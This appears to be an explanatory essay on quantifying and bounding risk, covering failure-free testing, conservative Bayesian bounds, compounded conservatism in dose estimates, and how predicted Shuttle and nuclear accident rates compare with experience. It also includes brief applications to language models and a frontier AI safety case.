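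Another source of optimism is omitted scenarios. A fault tree avoids part of the planning fallacy, because the analyst calculates the combined probability of many small risks instead of guessing it. But the tree can't include a failure that nobody thought of. Kahneman and Tversky also found that experts tend to assume normal conditions without saying so, and leave out possibilities such as war or sabotage. To correct for omissions without guessing, an analyst would need to know the share of actual failures at similar plants whose causes were missing from their fault trees. If it were a quarter, she could multiply the tree's total failure probability by 4/3.

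The last is overconfidence. People who give a range they are 98% sure contains the right answer should be wrong 2% of the time, but in the studies Kahneman and Tversky cite, they were typically wrong more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters did much better, probably because they make similar forecasts every day and soon find out whether they were right. Analysts who estimate the frequency of rare accidents get almost no feedback.

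Overconfidence can make a mean too low even when the median is right. If a 98% range contains the true value only 75% of the time, the real spread is about twice the stated one. Suppose an analyst uses a lognormal distribution with a standard error of a factor of 3, when it should be a factor of 9. Her mean is 1.8 times the median when it should be about 11 times, so it is about six times too low. But much of the evidence for overconfidence comes from questions such as the population of a country or the distance between two cities. To justify a sixfold correction to a failure probability, someone would need to show that the actual failure rates of similar equipment fall outside analysts' ranges about as often.

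## The case for reporting a bound with its confidence

An analyst with no record of how far similar estimates have missed can't calculate how much to correct her own, but she can use her evidence to set an upper bound on the failure probability and report her confidence in that bound. Software engineers developed many of the methods for doing this. Programs fail because of design faults rather than wear, and a new program may have no industry average to start from.

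### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency has a probability p of failing on any one demand. Its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 1,000, it would pass 3,000 tests in a row just under 5% of the time, and 4,600 about 1% of the time. So about 3,000 failure-free tests give 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the figure is 4,602, according to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. For a confidence of 1 − α, the formula is

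upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

*REIN* (2026) applies this formula to a language model that gives 16 wrong answers in 16 attempts at a question. With 90% confidence, the model's chance of answering correctly is at most 13.4%. For the invented pump, the 1,000 clean starts alone give a 95% bound of about 1 in 330, a little higher than the 1 in 420 that the analyst gets by including the industry data.

The 5% is the chance that software with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass the tests, not the chance that software which has passed is worse than 1 in 1,000. To calculate the second figure, the analyst needs a prior, a distribution for p that describes her beliefs before the tests. If she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the two figures are nearly the same. If she had good reason to think the software was poor, the same clean tests would leave her with more doubt.

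Good software often fails the tests needed to establish the bound. A program that fails on 1 demand in 2,000 fails half as often as the target allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. After one failure, the analyst needs about 4,740 tests in total for the same 95% confidence, provided nobody changes the program. As *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, tests count only for the version tested. A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

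The calculation assumes that the testers notice every failure. If their checks miss one failure in five, 3,000 tests with no detected failures support a bound of only 1 in 800. It also assumes that the tests are independent. A program that fails in certain circumstances will fail again whenever those exact circumstances recur, so running 300 different tests ten times each provides no more evidence than running each once, and the bound is about 1 in 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adapts the analysis for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. Finally, the calculation assumes that the tests include each type of demand in the same proportion as real use. If they leave out a type of emergency, they can't show how the software handles it, however many tests are run.

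The bound also depends on the formula used. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose statistical bound. After 3,000 tests with no failures, it gives a 95% bound of about 1 in 45, whereas the formula above gives 1 in 1,000. The paper accepts that, because the bound is so conservative, developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using the exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to bound the probability that a language model produces harmful output. Either bound could be labelled "95% confidence", so a reader can't tell from the label how much of the caution comes from the method.

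### Sizewell B and the limits of testing

Failure-free testing is practical for a target of 1 in 1,000, but not for the strictest targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for some time without failing. The observer should then give even odds that it will run for the same time again without failing. Civil aircraft are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To give even odds of another billion hours without a failure, the observer would need to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, explain that self-driving cars would similarly have to cover an infeasible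 distance to demonstrate very low accident rates by road testing alone.

Assessors therefore need other evidence, such as the quality of the design work, and have to judge how much confidence it justifies. Britain's nuclear industry faced this problem in the early 1990s with the Sizewell B reactor. The software in its main protection system was originally required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Regulators accepted the weaker claim on the basis of qualitative evidence, and extensive tests after licensing supported it with high confidence.

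According to Bishop and colleagues, people at one stage seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of a bound of 1 in 10,000, they could claim 1 in 1,000 and treat it as certain. But nobody had said how confident they were, or how confident they needed to be. Bishop and colleagues work out when this reasoning is justified.

### The worst prior consistent with a stated belief

In an ordinary Bayesian calculation, the analyst needs a complete prior, such as the pump's beta distribution. But an expert on a new piece of software may be able to defend only one statement about it, such as "I am 99% sure that its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000." Many distributions are consistent with that statement. In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst uses the one that gives the worst result.

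Suppose the expert claims that the failure probability is no higher than y, and has doubt x that this is true. The worst case follows in two steps:

1. With probability 1 − x, the claim is true. The worst possibility is that the failure probability is exactly y.
2. With probability x, the claim is false. The worst possibility is that the software fails on every demand.

The chance of failure on a random demand is therefore at most

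(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If the doubt x is 0.01 and the bound y is 0.001, the conservative failure probability is about 0.011, or 1 in 91. Almost all of that comes from the 1% doubt, so if the expert were equally sure of a bound ten times lower, the result would only fall to 0.0101. For the reasoning at Sizewell B to work, the experts would have needed to be 99.91% sure that the failure probability was at most 1 in 10,000 before they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues consider the method too conservative to be useful at this stage.

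The result improves quickly once the software handles some demands, because a program that failed every time would have failed on the first one. After some clean demands, the worst case is an intermediate failure probability, high enough to be dangerous but low enough for the software to have survived so far. For a claim of 1 in 2,000, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls as follows:

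| Failure-free demands | Expert 90% sure of the claim beforehand | Expert 99% sure of the claim beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 95 |
| 1 | 1 in 37 | 1 in 330 |
| 10 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 1,170 |
| 50 | 1 in 780 | 1 in 1,750 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,860 | 1 in 1,980 |

Most of the improvement depends on the expert's initial opinion. Without it, 50 demands without a failure give a 95% upper bound of only about 1 in 17 on the probability of failure per demand.

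The result never falls below 1 in 2,000, however many clean demands the software handles, because the method assigns all the probability the expert gives to lower values to exactly that figure. A real expert would eventually believe the true figure is lower. Bishop and colleagues solve this by letting the expert give a probability that the software has no faults, which can be plausible for a very simple program. If an expert who is 99% sure of the claim also gives a 50% chance of no faults, the worst-case result after 1,000 clean demands is about 1 in 5,300. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, study how the probability of no faults should rise as clean demands accumulate.

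Experts may also be able to defend other beliefs. For self-driving cars, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses the expert's confidence that the car meets its engineering goal and the lowest failure rate that current technology could achieve. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) uses claims that a system is at least as good as an earlier one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that software will keep working without failure.

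Bishop and colleagues want analysts to be able to use the result as if it were the true failure probability in the safety case for a larger system. But it isn't always safe to multiply two such results. Suppose a reactor has two protection systems, each with a worst-case failure probability of 0.011. Multiplying these gives about 1.2 in 10,000. If the 1% doubt about each system concerns the same assumption, and both systems always fail when that assumption is wrong, they fail together at least 1 time in 100.

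### Doubt about the argument itself

A calculated risk can be wrong because the reasoning behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated that chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

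P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The second term is then one in a million, so the catastrophe is about a thousand times as likely as the report states. If the report had instead estimated a risk of 1 in 1,000, the same chance of a flaw would raise the total by less than 1%, even if a flaw made the risk ten times higher.

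Flawed arguments are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had left a reaction out of their model.

The main example in "Probing the Improbable" is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. An analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put one such risk below 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions,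 but observers can exist only on a planet that has survived. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk fell to less than one in a trillion. So a flawed argument doesn't always mean a higher risk, and the probability of disaster if the argument fails is the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

Ord and colleagues reply that when the stated risk is tiny, almost any alternative value will be higher. This reply is persuasive for the most extreme figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the argument behind that figure had even a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, the real risk would depend almost entirely on the chance of disaster if the argument was wrong.

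Adding this doubt to an estimate doesn't necessarily make it conservative. If the analyst uses her best estimates of how likely the argument is to fail and how dangerous the system would then be, the result is still a best estimate. It becomes a bound when she replaces her estimate of the danger with the worst value she can't rule out. The formula x + y − xy is the extreme case, in which the system always fails if the claim is wrong.

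A second, independent argument reduces doubt about a safety claim, because both arguments would have to fail for the claim to be false. The main safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments: any black holes would evaporate; if they didn't, they would probably still be harmless; and if they were dangerous, similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

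In Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, similar reasoning applies to new aircraft, reactors and other critical systems. The Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima show that a carefully assessed system can still be dangerous. Suppose assessors are 99% sure that an aircraft has no more than a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight, and certain that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The worst-case risk on the next flight is

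0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000

or about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Improving the claim to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. To reduce the risk in early operation, the assessors need to make the claim less likely to be wrong or limit how bad the system could be if it is.

Accident-free operation also lowers the worst-case risk, but slowly. If assessors are 80% sure that the failure probability is no more than 1 in 100,000, they need about 1,000 accident-free demands before the worst-case risk falls to 1 in 10,000. This is a reason to introduce new systems in small numbers and monitor them closely. The 2024 paper also recommends that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have proved wrong, and by how much. Analysts could then use those records to estimate how much to doubt a claim, instead of guessing.

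### Confidence in frontier AI safety cases

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate the confidence in part of a safety case for a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most advanced general-purpose models. The main claim of the full case is that deploying the system doesn't create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The part they examined is the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. To do this, the developer must detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within the next five, and shut the system down within one more.

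The claim rests on seven elements. Three are judgments of how well the evidence supports each stage, three are assumptions about whether that evidence is relevant, and one is the assumption that the stages follow each other without delay. Barrett and colleagues gave them illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the evidence, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 for its relevance, and 0.8 for the timing. They then combined these in two ways:

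- Multiplying the probabilities, which assumes that the elements are independent, gives a confidence of about 0.17.
- Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 1 gives a lower bound that holds even if the elements aren't independent. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the bound is zero.

To reach 95% confidence by either method, each of the seven elements would need a probability of about 99.3%. In a case with 70 such elements, multiplying probabilities of 99.3% would give only about 61% confidence.

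A confidence of 0.17 is the calculated chance that this argument holds. The system might be harmless even if the argument is wrong, so the remaining 83% isn't the chance of a harmful attack. Because the method multiplies probabilities, a more thorough analyst who states another uncertain assumption always gets a lower result, even if the argument already depended on that assumption. As with the colliders, a second independent argument for the same claim could raise confidence, but the two methods as used here don't allow for one.

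The probabilities are hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues experimented with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing experts in different fields. On 100 forecasting questions about public events, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. When asked about eight possible objections to the cybersecurity case, it gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being right. Its answers varied little between runs, so the method is repeatable, but copies of the same model can all make the same mistake, and good calibration on public events is weak evidence that the panel can judge a developer's safety procedures.

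The developer also can't test for types of attack that no one has thought of, so the case relies on monitoring to detect them after deployment. But it is hard to know whether monitoring would detect them, or how much harm they would cause if it didn't.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the calculations are more useful for comparing versions of an argument than for deciding whether a system is safe enough. Many practitioners share these doubts. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, researchers interviewed 19 people about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive opinion. Graydon and Holloway reviewed some of these methods and found that they can give implausible results, and that their proponents had mostly illustrated them with examples rather than tested them.

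A developer could put the probability into the claim itself, by claiming that the chance of more than a stated amount of damage is below a stated percentage instead of claiming that the risk is acceptable. The developer might have more confidence in that weaker claim, and readers could see exactly what the developer was claiming.

### Implausible priors and uncertain judgments

The worst-case prior can be hard to believe, because an expert who is 99% sure that a program fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000 is unlikely to think that it would otherwise fail every time. If the expert can defend a limit of 1 in 100 even when the claim is wrong, the worst-case result falls from 0.011 to 0.0011. Because this judgment reduces the result tenfold, assessors should spend at least as much effort on how bad the system could be as on the original claim. If the expert can't defend any limit, the high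 result reflects how little they know, and a lower one would require an assumption they can't support.

The confidence figures are judgments too, except where they come directly from test counts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to use such figures when a decision can't wait, but it doesn't make them accurate. Experts can be too confident in a bound as well as in an estimate, so even a worst-case calculation can understate the risk. If claims that an assessor calls 99% certain turn out to be true only 90% of the time, the doubt in the earlier example should be 0.1 rather than 0.01, and the result rises from 0.011 to about 0.10.

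Readers may also mistake a bound for an estimate, as some did with upper bounds on cancer risk. Suppose one pump has passed 300 tests without a failure and another has passed 3,000. Their 95% upper bounds on the chance of failure are about 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, but the first pump may be just as reliable as the second. A manager who reads the bounds as estimates would replace the first pump, perhaps needlessly. If the report also gives a best estimate and the number of tests behind each bound, she can see that the difference may come entirely from the amount of testing.

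## What happens when cautious assumptions are multiplied

An upper bound with 95% confidence describes one quantity, such as the failure probability of one pump. Most risk estimates multiply several quantities, and multiplying their 95% bounds doesn't generally give a 95% bound on the result. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, assessors multiply five independent factors, each set at twice its expected value, and get 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum gives a more extreme example, in which the dose from an accident depends on how much radioactive material is present, what share escapes and what share of that passes through the filters. An analyst who sets each of the three at ten times its best estimate gets a dose 1,000 times the best estimate.

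Optimistic assumptions compound in the same way. If five factors are each set at half their expected values, the estimate is 1/32 of the expected risk. The Forum thinks compounded optimism is rarer, because analysts who make an optimistic assumption have usually made conservative ones as well.

### Five inputs with a threefold spread

To find out how improbable such a result is, an analyst needs a distribution for each input. Suppose a worker's dose is the product of five independent inputs, each with a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is three times its median. This is about as uncertain as the failure probability of the invented pump, whose 95th percentile is 2.8 times its median. Multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the calculation has three steps:

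1. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the logarithm of each input has a standard deviation of ln 3/1.645, or 0.668.
2. The logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 0.668 × √5, or 1.494.
3. The product's 95th percentile is e^(1.645 × 1.494), or about 11.7, times its median. Its mean is e^(1.494²/2), or about 3, times its median.

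| How the analyst calculates the dose | Multiple of the median dose | Chance that the true dose is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the five medians | 1 | 50% |
| Multiply the five means | 3 | 23% |
| Find the 95th percentile of the product | 11.7 | 5% |
| Multiply the five 95th percentiles | 243 | about 1 in 8,500 |

The last figure is near the 99.99th percentile. It is about 21 times the true 95th percentile and 80 times the mean, even though every input was set at its own 95th percentile. The true 95th percentile is much lower because a high value of one input usually comes with ordinary or low values of the others.

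*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) explains that the amount of compounding depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile the analyst chooses. Compounding is weaker when one input is much more uncertain than the rest. For example, *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* uses a World Health Organization method to estimate harmful concentrations of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid. The 95th percentile is 1.89 times the median for one input and 4.3 times the median for the other. Multiplying these ratios would give 8.1, but the correct combined ratio is about 4.9, not much more than the 4.3 from the larger input alone.

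Some critics of the EPA exaggerated the problem. They reasoned that if each of five inputs has a 5% chance of being too low, the final estimate has a 0.05⁵ chance of being too low, or about 1 in 3 million. Finkel points out that this counts only the cases in which all five inputs are too low. The final estimate can also be too low when one input is far too low and the other four are too high. In the example above, the correct chance is 1 in 8,500. But Finkel overstates his correction by comparing the critics' figure for five inputs with a true figure of 1 in 500 for three. For three equally uncertain inputs, the critics' method gives 1 in 8,000 and the correct answer is about 1 in 460.

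### When the mean is above the 95th percentile

Finkel's main reply to the complaint about compounding is again that the mean can be higher than the 95th percentile. He considers three inputs, each uncertain by a "factor of 100", by which he means about two standard deviations in either direction. The mean of their product is about 2,800 times the median, while the 95th percentile is about 700 times the median. Reporting the 95th percentile would therefore understate the average harm by a factor of four.

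This happens only when the uncertainty is very wide. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the formulas in step 3 above show that the mean is larger when

σ²/2 > 1.645σ, or equivalently σ > 3.29

At that point, the 95th percentile is more than 220 times the median. The product of the five inputs above has a σ of 1.494, less than half the value needed to reach it.

Several moderately uncertain inputs can together produce a log standard deviation of 3.29. Five would be enough if each had a 95th percentile about 11 times its median. But this doesn't justify multiplying their 95th percentiles, because the result would still be far above the mean. In Finkel's example, multiplying three 95th percentiles gives about 86,000 times the median, or 30 times the mean. Using three 90th percentiles instead gives about 2.5 times the mean, which he describes as barely conservative.

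For equally uncertain inputs, multiplying the 95th percentiles gives less than the mean of their product only if each input's 95th percentile is more than 220 times its median. In a footnote to the National Academies appendix, Finkel argues that every extra step then makes the result less conservative relative to the mean, and that this seriously undermines the complaint about compounding. The mathematics is right, but few measured inputs are that uncertain. The National Research Council suggests that estimates of a factory's emissions might be good to within a factor of 10 if based on tests, and a factor of 100 if based on general emission factors. If these ranges cover two standard deviations, the 95th percentiles are about 7 and 44 times the medians.

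Disagreements between scientific theories can produce much wider ranges. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe an analysis of perchloroethylene with three two-way choices: rat or mouse data, scaling by body weight or surface area, and a nonlinear or linear extrapolation to low doses. The highest risk estimate, which came from making the cautious choice each time, was 35,000 times the lowest. If an analyst treats the choices as independent and gives even odds on each, the highest estimate has a 1 in 8 chance of being right, so it is at most eight times the mean. If each cautious choice had only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, the highest estimate could be nearly 1,000 times the mean.

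Finkel's reply is therefore much stronger for cancer risks, where scientists disagree about the underlying theory, than for pumps with long test records.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The most direct remedy is to calculate the distribution of the product. A Monte Carlo simulation does this by drawing the inputs at random, as in the 59-run analysis of reactor cooling, but usually thousands of times. The analyst can then estimate the mean and the 95th percentile from the results. The National Research Council notes that testing every combination of 100 values for each of three inputs would take a million calculations, whereas 1,000 to 10,000 random draws might be almost as accurate.

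The results don't always support the critics of conservatism. In 1987, the EPA cut its estimate of the cancer potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 8.8. It had adopted a model with 46 biological parameters and used a best estimate for each. Two government scientists then ran the model 1,000 times, drawing each parameter's value from a plausible range. Finkel writes in *Has risk assessment become too conservative?* that their analysis suggested the EPA might have raised its original estimate by a factor of 1.5, instead of lowering it, if it had wanted a 95th percentile.

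The National Research Council describes a similar simulation for a coal-fired power plant, in which the EPA's risk estimate was at the 83rd percentile and the 95th percentile was 2.5 times higher. By contrast, *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* argues that the EPA's guidelines for hazardous waste sites led to clean-ups far more protective than its own criteria for acceptable risk required. Both findings are plausible, because compounding produces extreme results only if the analyst chooses cautious values for most of the inputs. A calculation with one or two cautious inputs, several neutral ones and a missing source of exposure could easily underestimate the risk.

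### Jamali's rule

Analysts often don't have a distribution for every input. Jamali warns that when they try to be reasonably conservative in these cases, they can become extremely conservative faster than experts would intuitively expect. The Forum reports that he suggests using a bounding value for one or two inputs and the mean for all the others, which should give a result close to the true 95th percentile.

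This works because the means of independent inputs multiply to give the mean of the product, so the means alone would give a best estimate. The bounding values then add a limited amount of caution. For the five inputs above, each mean is 1.25 times the median:

- With one bounding value, the result is 3 × 1.25⁴, or about 7.3 times the median dose, which is at the 91st percentile.
- With two, it is 3² × 1.25³, or about 17.6 times the median dose, which is at the 97th percentile.

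The true 95th percentile, 11.7, is between them. The Forum recommends two bounding values because some dose calculations have only a few inputs, but two bounding values add the most caution in those calculations. If there are only two inputs, both are at their 95th percentiles and the result is at the 99th.

The analyst also has to choose the right input to bound. Suppose one input has a 95th percentile 30 times its median, and the other four have 95th percentiles 1.5 times theirs. The true 95th percentile of the product is about 33 times the median. Bounding the most uncertain input gives 34 times the median, while bounding one of the others gives 14. An analyst can therefore follow the rule and still get an estimate much less conservative than intended.

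### Inputs that rise and fall together

So far, the inputs have been independent, but one mistake can affect several of them. In Finkel's example, an analyst who overlooks an indirect way that people are exposed to a chemical might underestimate both the average concentration they are exposed to and the number of people exposed. In its guidance on Monte Carlo studies, the EPA asks analysts to discuss and account for any moderate to strong correlations between inputs.

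Correlation greatly changes the result for the five inputs with a threefold spread. In this table, every pair of inputs has the same correlation between their logarithms:

| Correlation | Mean, as a multiple of the median | True 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Chance that the true dose is above 243 times the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 11.7 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 27 | 1 in 330 |
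| 0.5 | 28 | 70 | 1 in 59 |
| 1 | 264 | 243 | 1 in 20 |

Even with a correlation of 0.2, the true 95th percentile is higher than either version of Jamali's rule would give. With perfect correlation, multiplying the 95th percentiles gives the true 95th percentile, and the mean is higher still. Inputs that are only moderately uncertain can therefore produce the situation Finkel describes if they share a cause. A Monte Carlo simulation doesn't solve this by itself, because if it draws each input independently, it will give 11.7 whatever the real correlation is.

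The analyst should therefore look for shared causes before dismissing a high product as absurd. Inputs can also be negatively correlated, so that one tends to be low when another is high. The product is then less uncertain than it would be if the inputs were independent, and multiplying their upper percentiles overstates the risk even more.

### The factor of 200

The British operator's worst-case and "best-estimate" internal doses differed by a factor of around 200, which shows how much conservatism can build up in practice. The Forum lists 12 elements in a typical calculation of the dose from an airborne release, including the weather, people's breathing rates and how much local food they eat. If a cautious assumption about each element raised the dose by only about 55%, all 12 together would raise it roughly 200-fold. Some models assume that people eat more of a food than 97.5% of the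 population does. Analysts also usually set the share of material released on the high side, but they generally don't know by how much.

The operator's worst case was probably more than 200 times a true best estimate, because its own "best estimate" already included many conservative assumptions. If that estimate was five times too high, for example, the worst case was 1,000 times the true one. Comparing the operator's two figures could not reveal this, because both included those assumptions. The Forum suggests calculating a true best estimate as a check.

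It also advises analysts to look hard for unnecessary conservatism when a dose is just above a threshold, such as 20 to 40 millisieverts when the limit is 20. This can avoid pointless safety measures. But if analysts look only when a result is inconvenient, they will correct some estimates and leave equally conservative ones alone, which makes comparisons between risks less reliable.

Cautious assumptions can also build up without being multiplied. The Forum describes a store of self-heating radioactive packages cooled by a ventilation system. Specialists said they couldn't prove that the packages would not release radioactive material if the ventilation failed. The safety analysts therefore assumed a release, and after several weeks of work they concluded that the store would need another fan with its own power supply and generator. It then emerged that the specialists had ignored heat loss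 by conduction, assumed that nobody would restore the ventilation, and not worked out in detail how hot the packages had to be to release anything. A more detailed analysis showed that no release could reasonably occur. Jamali's rule would not have helped, because the problem was a yes-or-no assumption rather than a high percentile.

People may also rely on the same hidden caution more than once. The Forum warns that people can cite one conservatism in a safety case to answer a series of new problems until none of it is left. Suppose a dose estimate is ten times too high, and engineers then discover three separate problems that each triple the real dose. Each problem looks acceptable by itself, because three is less than ten. Together they multiply the dose by 27, so the estimate is now nearly three times too low.

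## How predicted failure rates compare with experience

Hidden caution raises a risk estimate and overlooked faults lower it, so an analyst has to compare predictions with what happened to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. When accidents are rare, there are few results to compare, and in the best-known cases the estimates were too high in some and too low in others.

### The Space Shuttle

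In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

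The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two vehicles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The engineers' estimate implies 1.35 expected losses in 135 flights and a 39% chance of two or more. On the managers' estimate, the chance of two or more was less than one in a million. The managers were far too optimistic, but two losses are too few to show that the engineers were right. The 95% confidence interval for the loss rate runs from about 1 in 560 flights to 1 in 19.

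The managers could have based their estimate on the record of similar rockets. To estimate the reliability of solid-fuel rockets like the Shuttle's two boosters, a range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

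Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous the Shuttle had been at earlier points. She put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12, according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. One earlier team had predicted 1 in 35, and another between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Hamlin found that the risk fell little over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. The risk later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank and more debris began to hit the vehicle. Over the whole programme, it fell almost tenfold.

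The retrospective figures are not an independent check, because NASA built the model after both accidents and included their causes. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on each of its first 24 flights, the Shuttle would have had a 12% chance of completing them all without a loss, as it did. Either NASA was fairly lucky or 1 in 12 is somewhat too high.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a careful analyst could have known at the time, by leaving out what NASA learned from the two accidents. They think the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found. So even a team without the managers' optimism would probably have underestimated the risk.

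They found similar gaps for other rockets. The early risk was about ten times the risk from known causes for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and three times for the American Atlas. Delta had almost no gap, because its engineers had replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket, Thor, which failed in 5 of its first 10 launches. From these ratios, Benjamin and colleagues derive a graded correction. An analyst would multiply the calculated risk by about five for a new technology developed under heavy time pressure, with safety no more important than cost or schedule, and double it for a cautious design that uses familiar technology.

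A graded correction is better than a uniform one because it responds to differences between projects. But nearly every grade is based on a single rocket programme, and the example cited for doubling the estimate is Delta, whose calculated risk needed almost no correction.

### Core damage at nuclear plants

Core damage means that a reactor's fuel has deteriorated so far that its radioactive contents could harm the public if they escaped. A core melt is more severe. In 1975, the Reactor Safety Study, the first full-scale probabilistic safety analysis of nuclear plants, estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Benjamin and colleagues count three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate.

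The prediction implies 0.75 accidents in that time. With only three accidents observed, the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted accidents runs from about 0.8 to 12. This range includes 1, so the study might have been right. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the early ratio was as high as ten, because the first two accidents happened within 4,000 reactor-years. But a count that stops soon after an accident tends to overstate the rate.

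The result also depends on which accidents people count. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) includes less famous accidents at commercial reactors in France and East Germany, and the NRC has collected several other counts.

| Accidents included | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reactors at Fukushima, among plants with similar containments | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |
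| All reactors that ever supplied a grid | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Commercial reactors with significant melting of fuel | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Only accidents with the highest international severity rating | 4 | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 |
| US light-water reactors (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 |

Raju argues that Fukushima should count as three accidents, because all three reactors are included in the total reactor-years. That is correct for calculating an average rate. But one tsunami disabled all three, so their failures provide less evidence about the rate than three separate accidents would. Rose and Sweeting also discuss whether accidents at one site are independent in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*.

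The NRC objects to all such averages because plants differ and have improved over time. In its review, estimates for 61 US reactors ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. At the median rate, the expected number of accidents over the US record would be 0.19, with a 17% chance of at least one. Three Mile Island therefore neither refutes nor confirms those estimates. The NRC accepts that a large gap between predicted and observed rates, together with knowledge of how the accidents happened, can be a reason to re-examine the models.

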